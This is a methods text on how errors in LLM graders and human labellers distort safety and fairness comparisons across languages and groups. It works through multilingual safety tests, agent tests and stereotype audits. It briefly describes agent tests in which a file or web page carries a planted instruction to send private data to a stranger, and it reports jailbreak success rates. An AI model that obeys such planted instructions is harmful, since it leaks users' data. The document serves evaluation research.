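| Offensiveness, 50 and over | 21.6 | 25.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Offensiveness, average of three age groups | – | – | 3.9 | 6.0 |

PDI improved estimates for the oldest group, for which the language model was least accurate, but made estimates worse on average across groups. The paper presents PDI as a way to improve estimates for the hardest groups. The results are encouraging for that narrower claim, though they come from only 20 trials.

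PDI could make estimates of a gap between groups less accurate. On offensiveness, the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points, far more than the error for the oldest group fell. The younger group had almost as many ratings as before (85 instead of 87), so the unequal weights are a more likely cause than the loss of labels.

The researchers first checked three more datasets for differences between groups in the language model's error. On two, about irony and hate speech, they judged the error rates to be about the same across groups and did not run PDI, because its predictions could only have fitted noise. On the third, about sarcasm, the language model erred most often for Black evaluators. PDI collected 31.7 ratings from them instead of 22.9 and reduced the error for that group slightly, from 8.7 points to 8.2. The average error across ethnic groups again rose, from 8.6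 points to 9.5.

Checking first is sensible, but a small sample is not enough. Even 1,000 ratings per dataset showed no significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Error rates on the irony data ranged from 25% to 39%, almost as widely as on the sarcasm data, although some of that range reflects different prompts. The paper suggests checking with only the initial random ratings. On the sarcasm data, about 11 of the first 100 would come from Black evaluators, far too few to detect a difference of 8 to 15 points.

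### How many labels a gap needs

To estimate a gap to within ±w with 95% confidence, using PPI and equal random samples, researchers need about

labels per group = (v₁ + v₂) / [(w/1.96)² − g₁ − g₂]

Here v is a group's disagreement rate minus its squared signed bias, and g is a(1 − a)/n, where a is the apparent rate among n graded responses. Since v can't exceed the disagreement rate, researchers who know only the disagreement rate can use it in place of v and will slightly overestimate the number of labels they need.

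In the hidden case, with 2,000 graded responses per language, a margin of ±5 points takes about 230 labels per language and a margin of ±3 points takes about 920. No number of labels can bring the margin below about ±1.9 points, because there are too few graded responses. For a single rate, Kim starts from the number of human labels that would be enough without a grader. If that number is 200 and the squared correlation between the grader and people is 0.7, 65 labels and 2,000 graded responses give the same precision. Even with unlimited graded responses, the study would need at least 60 labels.

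These formulas assume independent responses. Several responses to one prompt tend to resemble one another, and so do the grader's errors on them. If the sample contains k responses per prompt and the correlation between them is r, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (k − 1) × r

Suppose the 2,000 responses are five answers to each of 400 prompts, and the correlation is 0.3 for both the grader's verdicts and its errors. The factor is then 2.2. For a margin of ±5 points, researchers need about 640 labels per language if they label all five answers to each selected prompt, but only about 290 if they label one answer per prompt. It is therefore better to spread the labels over as many prompts as possible. When computing intervals, researchers should resample whole prompts instead of single responses.

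### When a validation sample expires

A validation sample measures how one grader, with one grading prompt, judges one set of responses. Arawjo asks researchers to report the grader's exact version, prompt and configuration, which also lets others tell whether an old sample still applies.

If only the grader or its prompt changes, researchers can run the new grader on the same responses and measure its errors against the existing human labels. But improving the prompt, or picking the best of several graders, still requires separate data, as Arawjo advises. If the definition of the behaviour changes, the responses also need new human labels.

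When the tested model is updated, researchers need new labels in every group, because the new version's responses may be easier or harder to grade. A check with only a few labels can detect only large changes. For example, if researchers labelled 200 of the old version's responses in group B and 50 of the new version's, the grader's signed bias would have to change by about 14 points for them to have an 80% chance of noticing.

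A change in the mix of languages makes a pooled correction wrong, even if the grader behaves as before in each language. In the hidden case, the grader's mean error is −4.2 points when the two languages are equally common. If B grows to 80% of the responses, the mean error becomes −7.2 points, and the old correction would give an overall unsafe rate of 15% when the true rate is 18%. Researchers who have kept a separate error estimate for each language only need to change the weights, unless the mix of topics or prompts within a language has also changed.

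## When the human labels also differ between groups

Human labelers make mistakes too, and every method of correcting a grader moves a group's rate to the rate in its reference labels, even if those labels are wrong. In the hidden case, 20% of the responses in language B are unsafe. If the people who label B miss a fifth of them, the rate in the reference labels is 16%. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), the Rogan-Gladen correction and the human labels alone would then all give about 16%, and the estimated gap between B and English would be 6 points instead of 10. Collecting more labels would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

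### Errors in the reference

Raters' errors distort a rate the same way a grader's do. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the labelled rate is off by the raters' false alarms minus their misses, so a corrected gap is off by the difference between the two groups' errors. If the raters in both languages miss a fifth of the unsafe responses, the rates are 8% and 16% instead of 10% and 20%, and the gap is 8 points instead of 10. If only B's raters miss a fifth, but they also wrongly flag 5% of the safe responses, each kind of error affects 4% of B's responses. The errors cancel, so B's rate is exactly right even though 8% of its labels are wrong.

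Choi and colleagues add that the grader's measured error rates then describe its agreement with the raters, not with the truth. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses in B are unsafe and the grader flags 100 of them. If the raters miss 40 of the 200 at random, the grader will have flagged about 20 of those 40. These correct flags count as false alarms, so its measured specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.97. If the grader's 100 misses instead include all 40, its measured sensitivity rises from 0.50 to 0.63, and it looks better than it is because it missed the same responses as the raters. In both cases the corrected rate is 16%, although 20% of the responses are unsafe.

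Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, tested how much label errors affect fairness audits of ordinary classifiers. They kept each classifier fixed, flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random, and recomputed its calibration error for the largest and the smallest demographic group. On every dataset, the flips changed this figure by a larger percentage for the smallest group. When they flipped 10% of the labels in a test of income prediction, the calibration error changed by at least 20%. Random flips are about equally common in every group, so equal rates of label error can still affect the groups' results unequally. The experiment doesn't show how large the problem is in practice, since real labelling errors are rarely random.

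### Why labels differ between groups

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) report how three people and GPT-4 labelled the same 1,000 responses for toxicity. Experts had determined the correct labels, judging 65.0% of the responses toxic.

| Annotator | Marked toxic | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 53.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Person 2 | 62.7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
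| Person 3 | 60.1% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 0.80 | 0.87 |

If person 1 had labelled these responses in English and person 2 had labelled perfect translations of them, the reference labels would have shown a 9.1-point gap between two sets of responses with the same content. The human labellers were only slightly more accurate than GPT-4.

Evaluations in many languages usually need a separate team for each language, as in the joint safety test led by Singapore, and the teams may differ in skill. In Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc's *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024), agreement was 0.1 to 0.4 points higher among experts than among crowd workers. A project that can find experts for English but only crowd workers for Swahili should expect noisier labels in Swahili.

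For some groups, suitable raters are slow and expensive to recruit, or impossible to find, so researchers may ask other people to estimate how members of the group would judge a text. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, compared such estimates with ratings from the group members themselves, using 120 online comments and groups defined by gender. People tended to underestimate how many members of the group would find a comment toxic, and their errors were larger when they did not belong to the group. Language models did better, and for women's ratings, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. But Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on small or rarely represented groups, whose members are also the hardest to recruit.

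The grader may also influence the raters. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) describe saving time by having a strong model draft the reference labels for people to verify, and they advise using a different model from the one under test. Suppose the raters instead start from the grader's own verdicts and correct its false alarms but only half of its misses. The reference rate in B falls to 15%, and the grader's sensitivity there appears to be 0.67 instead of 0.50. In English, where the grader misses little, the rate falls only to 9.5%. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining hypotheses, the raters could see neither the model's judgments nor each other's labels, which rules out this problem.

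Some studies use a second model as the reference, as Crayton did for the pressure prompts. Chen and colleagues warn that language models share training data and methods, so their errors may be strongly related. Human labels are not entirely independent of the grader either. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the raters' biases.

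### Disagreement without a single correct label

Sometimes raters disagree because more than one label is reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three sources of variation in human ratings. Raters may interpret a response differently, make careless mistakes, or find both "yes" and "no" reasonable and have to pick one.

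Requiring raters to pick one label can create a gap by itself. Suppose that in both languages 10% of the responses are clearly unsafe and another 20% could reasonably be labeled safe or unsafe. If the English raters call a fifth of the doubtful responses unsafe and the raters in B call three fifths of them unsafe, the reference rates are 14% and 22%. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable. Here, that would show that 10% of the responses are clearly unsafe and 30% are at least arguably unsafe in both languages, so the eight-point gap comes entirely from how raters settle doubtful cases. In a test of five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues selected after allowing for such cases.

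If people in the two groups really hold different standards of politeness or harm, there is no single true gap that a correction could recover, so researchers have to decide whose standard to use. When each group's own members label its responses, the gap measures how much more often the model breaks local standards in one group than in the other. It can be large even if the model writes the same things in both languages. When one bilingual team labels all the responses by the same criteria, the gap reflects differences in what the model wrote, as that team judges them. A company that wants to know whether its product offends local users needs the local standard, while a researcher studying whether safety training in English carries over to Swahili needs the common one.

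Disagreement between human raters also complicates the claim that a grader is as good as a person. To support that claim, researchers often compare how well the grader agrees with a pooled human label, such as the median rating, to how well individual raters agree with each other. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that this favours the grader, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. They instead compared each person with the median of the other raters. On three software-engineering benchmarks, the best graders from the original studies all scored below this human baseline overall.

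One benchmark used commit messages, which describe changes to code. On nearly half of the messages, the six raters' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. GPT-4 seemed better than people at judging how well these contested messages explained a change, but the fairer baseline reduced its advantage. Selecting contested items also makes people look worse, because the items are chosen for these raters' disagreement. On contested code summaries, a person put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo. So if raters disagree more in B than in English, a grader may seem to match human performance in B even if it is less accurate there.

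### More raters, adjudication and shared responses

Using several raters per response removes some random mistakes. If three raters each miss a fifth of the unsafe responses in B independently, their majority vote misses only 10%, and the labelled rate rises from 16% to 17.9%. If all three miss the same fifth, it stays at 16%. Amin and colleagues express this limit in a formula for the average of k ratings:

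mean squared error = bias² + c × V + (1 − c) × V / k

Here V is the variance of one rater's errors and c is the correlation between raters' errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows.

Majority voting increases the error rate on a kind of response that raters usually get wrong. If each rater independently misses 60% of the unsafe responses, a majority of three misses 65%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small model that accepted 79% of the wrong answers it judged. Its J of 0.09 means its verdicts contained a little information, but a majority vote over its repeated verdicts would still accept most wrong answers.

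Stricter labeling rules can widen the differences between groups. *Tiny Moves* counts an error only when both raters flag it independently. If each rater catches 90% of unsafe responses in English and 80% in B, this rule catches 81% in English and 64% in B, so the gap in sensitivity grows from 10 points to 17.

Another option is adjudication, in which experts settle the correct label. Walter and Irwig caution against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because that assumption biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Choi and colleagues suggest adjudicating a calibration set to estimate the raters' sensitivity and specificity. Those estimates are then used to correct the labelled rate, just as they would be for a grader. If the raters in B raise no false alarms and have a sensitivity of 0.80, the corrected rate is 0.16/0.80, or 20%. With 200 ordinary labels and 40 adjudicated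 unsafe responses, the standard error of B's rate rises from 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. The adjudicators must also review some responses on which the raters agreed, or they will never find the unsafe ones that every rater missed.

Researchers can also have both teams label a shared set of *anchor* responses, using translations or bilingual raters. Suppose the English team marks 50 of 250 anchors unsafe, and the team for B marks 40 of those 50 and no others. Dividing B's labelled rate of 16% by 0.8 gives 20% by the English team's standard. This conversion assumes the team for B judges translated anchors the same way as responses the model wrote in B, which might include slang or local references that translations lack. Anchors put both rates on the same scale but can't show which team is right.

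### Latent-class models

If researchers have only one label per response and don't know how reliable it is, they can't determine the true rate without further assumptions. With several labels, they can fit a *latent-class model*, which treats the true label as unobserved. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed such a model for errors in patient records. In its basic form, it assumes that raters err independently once the true label is given. The share of responses that three raters all flag is then

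true rate × s₁s₂s₃ + (1 − true rate) × f₁f₂f₃

where s is each rater's sensitivity and f is each rater's false-alarm rate. Similar equations hold for the other seven patterns of verdicts, and the fitted values are those that best reproduce how often each pattern occurs.

The model generally needs at least as many observed frequencies as unknowns. Three raters produce eight patterns, but only seven frequencies are free because the eight add up to 100%.

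| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one language | 3 | 5 |
| Three raters, one language | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters, one language | 15 | 9 |
| Two raters, two languages, same error rates in both | 6 | 6 |
| Two raters, two languages, separate error rates | 6 | 10 |

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, proposed the fourth design for two medical tests in two populations with different rates of disease. For comparing languages, it conveniently needs only a grader and one person as the two raters, but it assumes that each rater is equally accurate in both languages, which is the point in doubt. In the hidden case, the grader flags 10.8% of the responses in both languages, so under this assumption the true rates must be equal. But the human labels give 10% and 16%, so no set of six values can explain both results. Lewis and Torgerson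 (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, add that the design can perform very poorly when the two true rates are similar.

Collecting three or more verdicts in each language and fitting the model separately is safer, but the raters' errors must still be independent. Suppose a fifth of the unsafe responses in B contain coded insults that none of the three raters recognize, and each rater catches 90% of the rest. The model will estimate an unsafe rate of 16% and a sensitivity of 0.90 for each rater, when the true values are 20% and 0.72. It will still fit the data perfectly, and adding more raters who miss the same insults will not reveal the problem.

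Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by a median of 9 points and underestimated how common the disease was. Standard checks identified the correct pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly pointed to the two unrelated tests 50% to 65% of the time. Researchers can add terms for related errors, but each term adds an unknown, and with three raters the model already needs every observed frequency to estimate the unknowns it has.

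Borderline responses can also produce related errors, because they are harder for every rater. *AGORA* (2026), on combining the ratings of several language-model judges, shows that if quality is continuous, Dawid and Skene's classes are the wrong model, and the estimates converge to the closest approximation instead of the truth. Chen and colleagues prove that if errors may be related in any way, and nothing else is known about the raters, the verdicts are compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%.

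### How wrong the labels would have to be

Researchers who can't pin down the raters' error rates can still set plausible limits on them and report the resulting range for the gap. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b, Chen and colleagues show that a labelled rate w implies

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ true rate ≤ w / a

with any limit below 0% or above 100% cut off there. Suppose the labelled rates are 10% in English and 16% in B, and the raters in both languages have a sensitivity of at least 0.80 and a specificity of at least 0.98. The true rate is then between 8.2% and 12.5% in English and between 14.3% and 20% in B. The gap is between 1.8 and 11.8 points, so label errors within these limits could not reverse it. Sampling error comes on top. With PPI and 200 labels per language, the range widens to about −4 to 18 points.

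The limits need supporting evidence. Chen and colleagues recommend using lower confidence bounds on sensitivity and specificity, preferably from a separate validation sample. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly advises correcting a judge's verdicts only for cases the calibration data cover, and reporting a set of possible values for the rest. A team with adjudicated labels only in English could likewise correct the English rate and give a range for B.

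We can also work out what errors would erase the gap. The table shows what the true gap would be, in points, at different error rates among the raters in B, assuming the English labels are correct.

| Raters' sensitivity in B | No false alarms | 2% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 8% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.6 | −1.3 |
| 0.90 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| 0.80 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 1.1 |

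If the raters in B miss no unsafe responses but wrongly flag 6.7% of the safe ones, the gap disappears. That rate is plausible, because the three people in Chen and colleagues' toxicity data wrongly flagged between 7% and 20% of the harmless responses. Misses alone are much less likely to explain the gap, because the English raters would have to overlook 37.5% of the unsafe responses while the raters in B overlooked none.

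The most useful check is therefore to adjudicate a random sample of the responses that the raters in B flagged. The gap would vanish only if at least 37.5% of the flagged responses (60 of every 160) were safe. If adjudicators reviewed 50 and found only 5 safe, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 4% to 21%. That is below 37.5%, so false alarms in B could not explain the whole gap.

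## Three alignment evaluations examined

Few published evaluations report enough about their grader to show how its errors could have changed a comparison. Three that do, at least in part, concern safety across languages, stereotypes tied to users' names, and pressure on a model to describe things that don't exist.

### Safety in ten languages

In the ten-language test led by Singapore, every language stayed within about 10 to 15 points of English on the share of acceptable responses. Vij and colleagues used human labels for these rates, so the grader's errors did not affect them. A team without annotators in ten languages would have had only the grader's verdicts. Those differed from the human ones in more than 5% of cases in six languages. English was not among the six, so its disagreement rate was at most 5%. Since a gap can be off by at most the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates,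 the grader alone could have distorted the gaps by this much:

| Language | Disagreement with people | Largest possible error in the gap with English, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | 23.9 |
| Telugu | 15.0% | 20.0 |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | 15.6 |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 13.9 |
| French | 8.3% | 13.3 |
| Korean | 6.7% | 11.7 |

In Japanese, Telugu and Mandarin, that is enough to hide a gap of 15 points completely, or to double it.

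The limits are probably loose for acceptability. The grader judged both acceptability and refusals, and the published figure for each language does not separate them. The French team reported them separately, disagreeing with the grader on acceptability in only 3% of cases and on refusals in 8%, so the French figure of 8.3% may mostly reflect refusals. If 3% is used for French, the gap in acceptability between French and English could be off by at most 8 points.

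The Japanese team published full counts for 400 prompts, each answered by both models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the grader | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Misses | 40 | 19 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |

The grader agreed with people about acceptability on 92.6% of the 800 responses, but it rated 59 of the 111 unacceptable ones as acceptable. It would have shrunk the gap between the two models from 12.8 points to 7.5. For model 1, it made Japanese responses look ten points safer than people judged them. If the grader had made no mistakes in English, that error could have hidden a ten-point gap between the two languages.

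The grader also made mistakes in English. In all languages, it disagreed with people most often over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The grader often accepted these responses. In English, it disagreed with people most on privacy prompts, where such responses were common. If the harmful responses it missed made up the same share of all responses in English as in Japanese, the errors would cancel out and leave the gap between the two languages unchanged. Checking this requires the same four counts for English, on the same prompts and separately for each model.

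The grader also tends to accept unsafe responses that include a warning, which could make its errors unequal even if it read every language equally well. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by partial instructions. The more often they do this in a language, the more unsafe responses the grader will miss. In Farsi, the problem was more often a single unsafe detail. In 21 cases out of 496, the annotator found the English response acceptable and the Farsi one unacceptable. Most of these Farsi responses were generally safe apart from a detail, such as advice to talk directly to a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms. The grader missed such details and accepted the responses.

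Relying on the grader alone would have distorted refusal rates more. Among the acceptable Japanese responses, people counted 376 refusals and the grader only 217. In Farsi, the grader missed refusals unless they came at the start of the response. The Kenyan team, however, reports that in Kiswahili the grader counted significantly more refusals than people did. By the grader's counts, a model that refused equally often in Farsi and Kiswahili would have seemed more cautious in Kiswahili.

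The Japanese team also reported a small comparison that did rely on the grader. On 48 prompts about private and sensitive information, the grader accepted 91.7% of model 1's responses in Japanese and 89.6% in English. The team takes this as a hint that Japanese was slightly safer, but calls for a larger set. The difference is one response, 44 against 43. If the grader missed half of the unacceptable Japanese responses here too, the true acceptance rate in Japanese would be about 83%, which would make Japanese look less safe than English unless the grader had missed about as many in English.

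### How far to trust the human labels

The accuracy of the published gaps depends on the human labels, and annotators could see the grader's verdict and which model had written the response. In the Japanese data, they agreed with all 52 of the grader's "unacceptable" verdicts. They may have partly deferred to the grader, in which case some of those verdicts were false alarms that the counts don't show.

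In Farsi and Telugu, one person labelled all the responses. The French and English annotators once reached opposite verdicts on similar responses about how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement. The French annotator thought the details were enough to act on, and the English annotator did not.

The Korean team's jailbreaking figures indicate the size of this problem. The team compared the outcomes of the same attacks in Korean and English. Where the model's answers really differed, the attack succeeded only in Korean 98 times and only in English 29 times. In another 19 cases, the answers were alike, but the Korean annotators counted the attack as successful and the English annotators did not. In one of these, they disagreed about whether "4ever" matched the password "F0r3v3r". If the comparison covered both models' answers to all 251 jailbreaking prompts, the real differences made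 the attack success rate 13.7 percentage points higher in Korean than in English, and the annotators' differences amounted to 3.8 points. The conclusion that Korean is more vulnerable still holds, but a gap of three or four points between two languages in this test might come entirely from the annotators.

### Agents in nine languages

The institutes' next joint test covered agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two agents handled 156 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

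The tasks were of three kinds. In malicious tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused. In injection tasks, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent read contained a planted instruction, for example to send private data to a stranger. The agent passed if the planted instruction was not carried out, but failed if it refused the user's request. In the remaining tasks, the request was harmless but vague or easy to carry out unsafely, and a good agent would ask for clarification or leave out the sensitive part.

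Human graders passed one agent on 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 14% to 35%. Two automated graders also judged each run. The larger one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the smaller one on 23% to 41%, with the highest rates in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If the larger grader is used to compare the languages where it disagreed least and most, the gap in pass rates could be off by as much as 51 percentage points.

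That limit leaves open whether the errors cancel between languages, but there are signs that they often don't. Both graders were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. Leniency in English and strictness in Mandarin both make Mandarin look worse by comparison. The direction of the errors can also depend on the topic. In Farsi, the smaller grader's mistakes on fraud were mostly too lenient, but its mistakes on sensitive information were slightly more often too strict than too lenient.

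The Japanese team's results directly show how grader errors affect the comparison between English and Japanese, because they include pass rates from people and from one of the automated graders in both languages. The table shows the English pass rate minus the Japanese pass rate, in percentage points. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of task | Tasks per language | Agent | Gap according to people | Gap according to the grader |
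|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 93 | A | +5 | +8 |
| Malicious | 93 | B | +6 | +19 |
| Injection | 38 | A | +8 | −3 |
| Injection | 38 | B | −5 | +3 |
| Harmless but risky | 25 | A | −4 | −15 |
| Harmless but risky | 25 | B | −7 | +24 |

In three of the six rows, the grader reverses the sign of the difference. For all tasks combined, people found agent B about equally safe in the two languages, with pass rates of about 26% in English and 25% in Japanese. The grader gave 46% and 30%, so anyone relying on it would have reported that agent B's safeguards were much weaker in Japanese.

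Some of this is chance, since a single task in the last two rows changes a rate by four percentage points. For agent B in the last row, the grader distorted the gap by about 31 points. If the grader and the human labels disagreed only as often as the published rates require, the 95% interval for that distortion would run from about 7 to 54 points, and any further disagreements would widen it. The gaps in the human labels are also uncertain. With 156 tasks per language and a pass rate of 40%, the margin of error for a gap is about 11 points, or somewhat less after accounting for the tasks being the same in both languages. Each agent also attempted each task only once. The human labels therefore give little evidence of a difference between English and Japanese in either direction.

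Agent A's results in English show how an overall rate can hide large errors. People and the grader each passed 88 of the 156 tasks, but the grader passed 15 more of the malicious tasks than people did and 15 fewer of the injection tasks. As a result, the agent was 16 points safer on injection tasks than on malicious ones by people's scores, but 39 points less safe by the grader's scores.

One possible reason is that the grader first had to work out which kind of task it was grading. The right verdict depends on this, because a refusal is a pass in a malicious task and a failure in a harmless one. In one case, both graders treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The French team pointed out that the evaluators already knew each task's kind, and wrote a new grading prompt that no longer requires the grader to guess it. That change would be easy to make and might remove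 much of the error. But the Farsi team found that one grader disagreed with people on only 4% of the injection tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the Japanese team's results. The two teams may have been describing different graders, because the model labels in the Japanese results do not always match those in the main text.

The human labels also have a weakness, because some annotators marked doubtful runs as passes or failures while others preferred to mark them as not assessable. The main pass rate is the share of all tasks that passed, so a team that marked a run as not assessable would report a lower rate than a team that passed the same behaviour. The institutes fixed one earlier problem by keeping the graders' verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

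A correction based on sensitivity and specificity would need four counts for each agent, language and kind of task. The Japanese results give only the totals, but these are enough to calculate the grader's mean error, the only quantity that prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts. PPI would add little here because people labelled every task. It might not help in a larger test either, with graders judging thousands of tasks and people labelling 156 per language. If a grader disagrees with people on 25% of tasks and has a signed bias of ten points, and the true pass rate is 40%, its errors vary as much as the human labels do. PPI would then be no more precise than the 156 labels alone, so improving the grader would help more than enlarging the test.

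Seah and colleagues also report a difference that correcting the labels would not remove. In Farsi, the agents often failed to run the translated tools, so they finished fewer of the harmful tasks they had begun. The Farsi team thinks this also explains why some planted instructions failed, and expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

### Stereotypes and users' names

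ChatGPT can store a user's name, and its answers may vary with the gender or race the name suggests. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested six OpenAI models for this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. The models are now old, but the study is still a useful example of automated grading at a scale people could not match. The team took 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT users and generated responses to each with different names stored, such as Ashley or Anthony. GPT-4o then compared the responses in pairs.

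For gender, the grader saw one response written for a woman's name and one for a man's, without knowing which was which. It had to say whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. A *forward* stereotype is a pair in which the stereotyped assignment matches the names actually used, and a *reverse* stereotype is one in which it is the opposite. The published measure is the difference:

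net rate = forward rate − reverse rate

The subtraction is necessary because a chatbot's responses vary at random. Suppose it answers a request for "ECE" project ideas with education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of the pairs, the woman will get education projects and the man will get engineering projects, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse will happen, so the net rate is correctly zero.

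The same subtraction cancels some of the grader's false alarms. If the names have no effect on the responses, and the grader can't tell which response went to whom, any harmless difference it mistakes for a stereotype is equally likely to count as forward or reverse. Hiding the groups was essential because early versions of the grader, which were shown which response went to which group, labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the team swapped the groups.

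False alarms don't cancel if the responses vary with the user's name in a harmless way that the grader flags as a stereotype. For instance, GPT-4o mini used female pronouns for a story's main character slightly more often when the user had a woman's name. Suppose people find this harmless, but the grader flags 100 of 1,000 pairs of stories because their heroes differ in gender. If names had no effect, the heroes' genders would match the users' in about 50 of those pairs (forward) and be swapped in the other 50 (reverse). If they match in 60, the net rate is (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2%, all of it from false alarms.

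Netting doesn't repair misses either. If the grader recognizes the same share of forward and reverse stereotypes, and its false alarms cancel, then

measured net rate = (share it reads correctly − share it reads backwards) × true net rate

The factor in brackets has the same role as Youden's J. If it were 0.8 for gender and 0.4 for race, equally common stereotypes would look twice as common for gender as for race.

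That possibility matters because the study found lower rates of harmful stereotypes for race than for gender in most areas. To check the grader, Eloundou and colleagues had crowd workers rate pairs of responses to public prompts, with 50 pairs for gender. The table shows how closely the average human rating followed GPT-4o's and how often the two had the same sign. The last column is for another grader, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

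| Names compared | Correlation, GPT-4o | Same sign, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 |

If each comparison used about 50 pairs, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.77 to 0.92 for gender and 0.07 to 0.57 for Hispanic names, so the difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. The team also tried several Llama and Claude models as graders and concluded that they did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That conclusion is fair for gender and for Asian and Black names, but for Hispanic names the largest Llama model's correlation was twice GPT-4o's, so a different grader might have been worth using there.

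The correlations don't measure how much the grader overstates or understates a rate. The team also chose the 50 pairs for gender to cover the whole range of the grader's ratings, while the grader would rate nearly all pairs from ordinary chats close to zero. Correlation tends to be higher in a sample this spread out. For random chats, the measured net rate for gender was below 0.1% in every model, and even a tiny imbalance in false alarms could produce or hide such a rate. If people and the grader disagreed on 1% of random pairs, estimating the grader's mean error to within 0.05 percentage points would require people to label about 150,000 of them. Sampling more heavily from the pairs that the grader flags would help, but the unflagged pairs would still need many labels.

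The larger differences are more convincing. When asked to write a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a net rate of over 2% for gender, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. In four models, gender stereotyping was also about 3 to 12 times as high before the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, as after it. To create a difference that large, the grader would have to be far less sensitive to stereotypes in the later responses.

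Random errors can't explain most of the gender result. Across 66 kinds of task, GPT-4o mini's reverse rates were about a tenth of its forward rates, whereas random errors would make the two equal. The rest is either real stereotyping or false alarms that depend on the names, and the grader's close match with human ratings for gender makes real stereotyping more likely. For race, and especially for Hispanic names, the evidence doesn't show whether the models stereotyped less or the grader detected less of it. Eloundou and colleagues say readers should keep the weaker agreement with human ratings in mind.

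### Pressure to describe invented things

Crayton asked six models 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and compared how often the models made unsupported claims when prompts put more or less pressure on them. Mistral Large 3 supplied the main reference labels for checking the automatic pipeline, and another model, MiniMax M3, served as a second rater.

In the audit of 288 responses described earlier, which was balanced across six prompt conditions, the pipeline had an overall F1 of 0.916. But its false-alarm rate was 2.6% in one condition (1 of 38 negatives) and 33.3% in another (7 of 21).

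These extremes are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.5% to 13.5% and 17% to 55%. A test across all six conditions found no significant difference in false-alarm rates (p = 0.105), and the largest difference between two conditions was not significant after correction for 15 pairwise comparisons. Crayton calculates that detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% would take about 292 negatives per condition, while the balanced audit had between 20 and 38. The audit shows that a high F1 is compatible with very unequal errors, but it doesn't prove that this pipeline's errors were unequal.

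A second audit of 550 responses deliberately included many difficult ones, and gave a very different picture:

| | Balanced audit | Hard-case audit |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.916 | 0.669 |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 66% |
| Specificity | 89% | 86% |
| Youden's J | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Both audits used the same pipeline. The drop comes mainly from misses, which are much more common among difficult responses. The conditions also ranked differently in the two audits. For a prompt called "Authority", 63% of the pipeline's positives were correct in the hard-case audit, one of the lowest shares among the six conditions, but 97% were correct in the balanced audit, the highest share.

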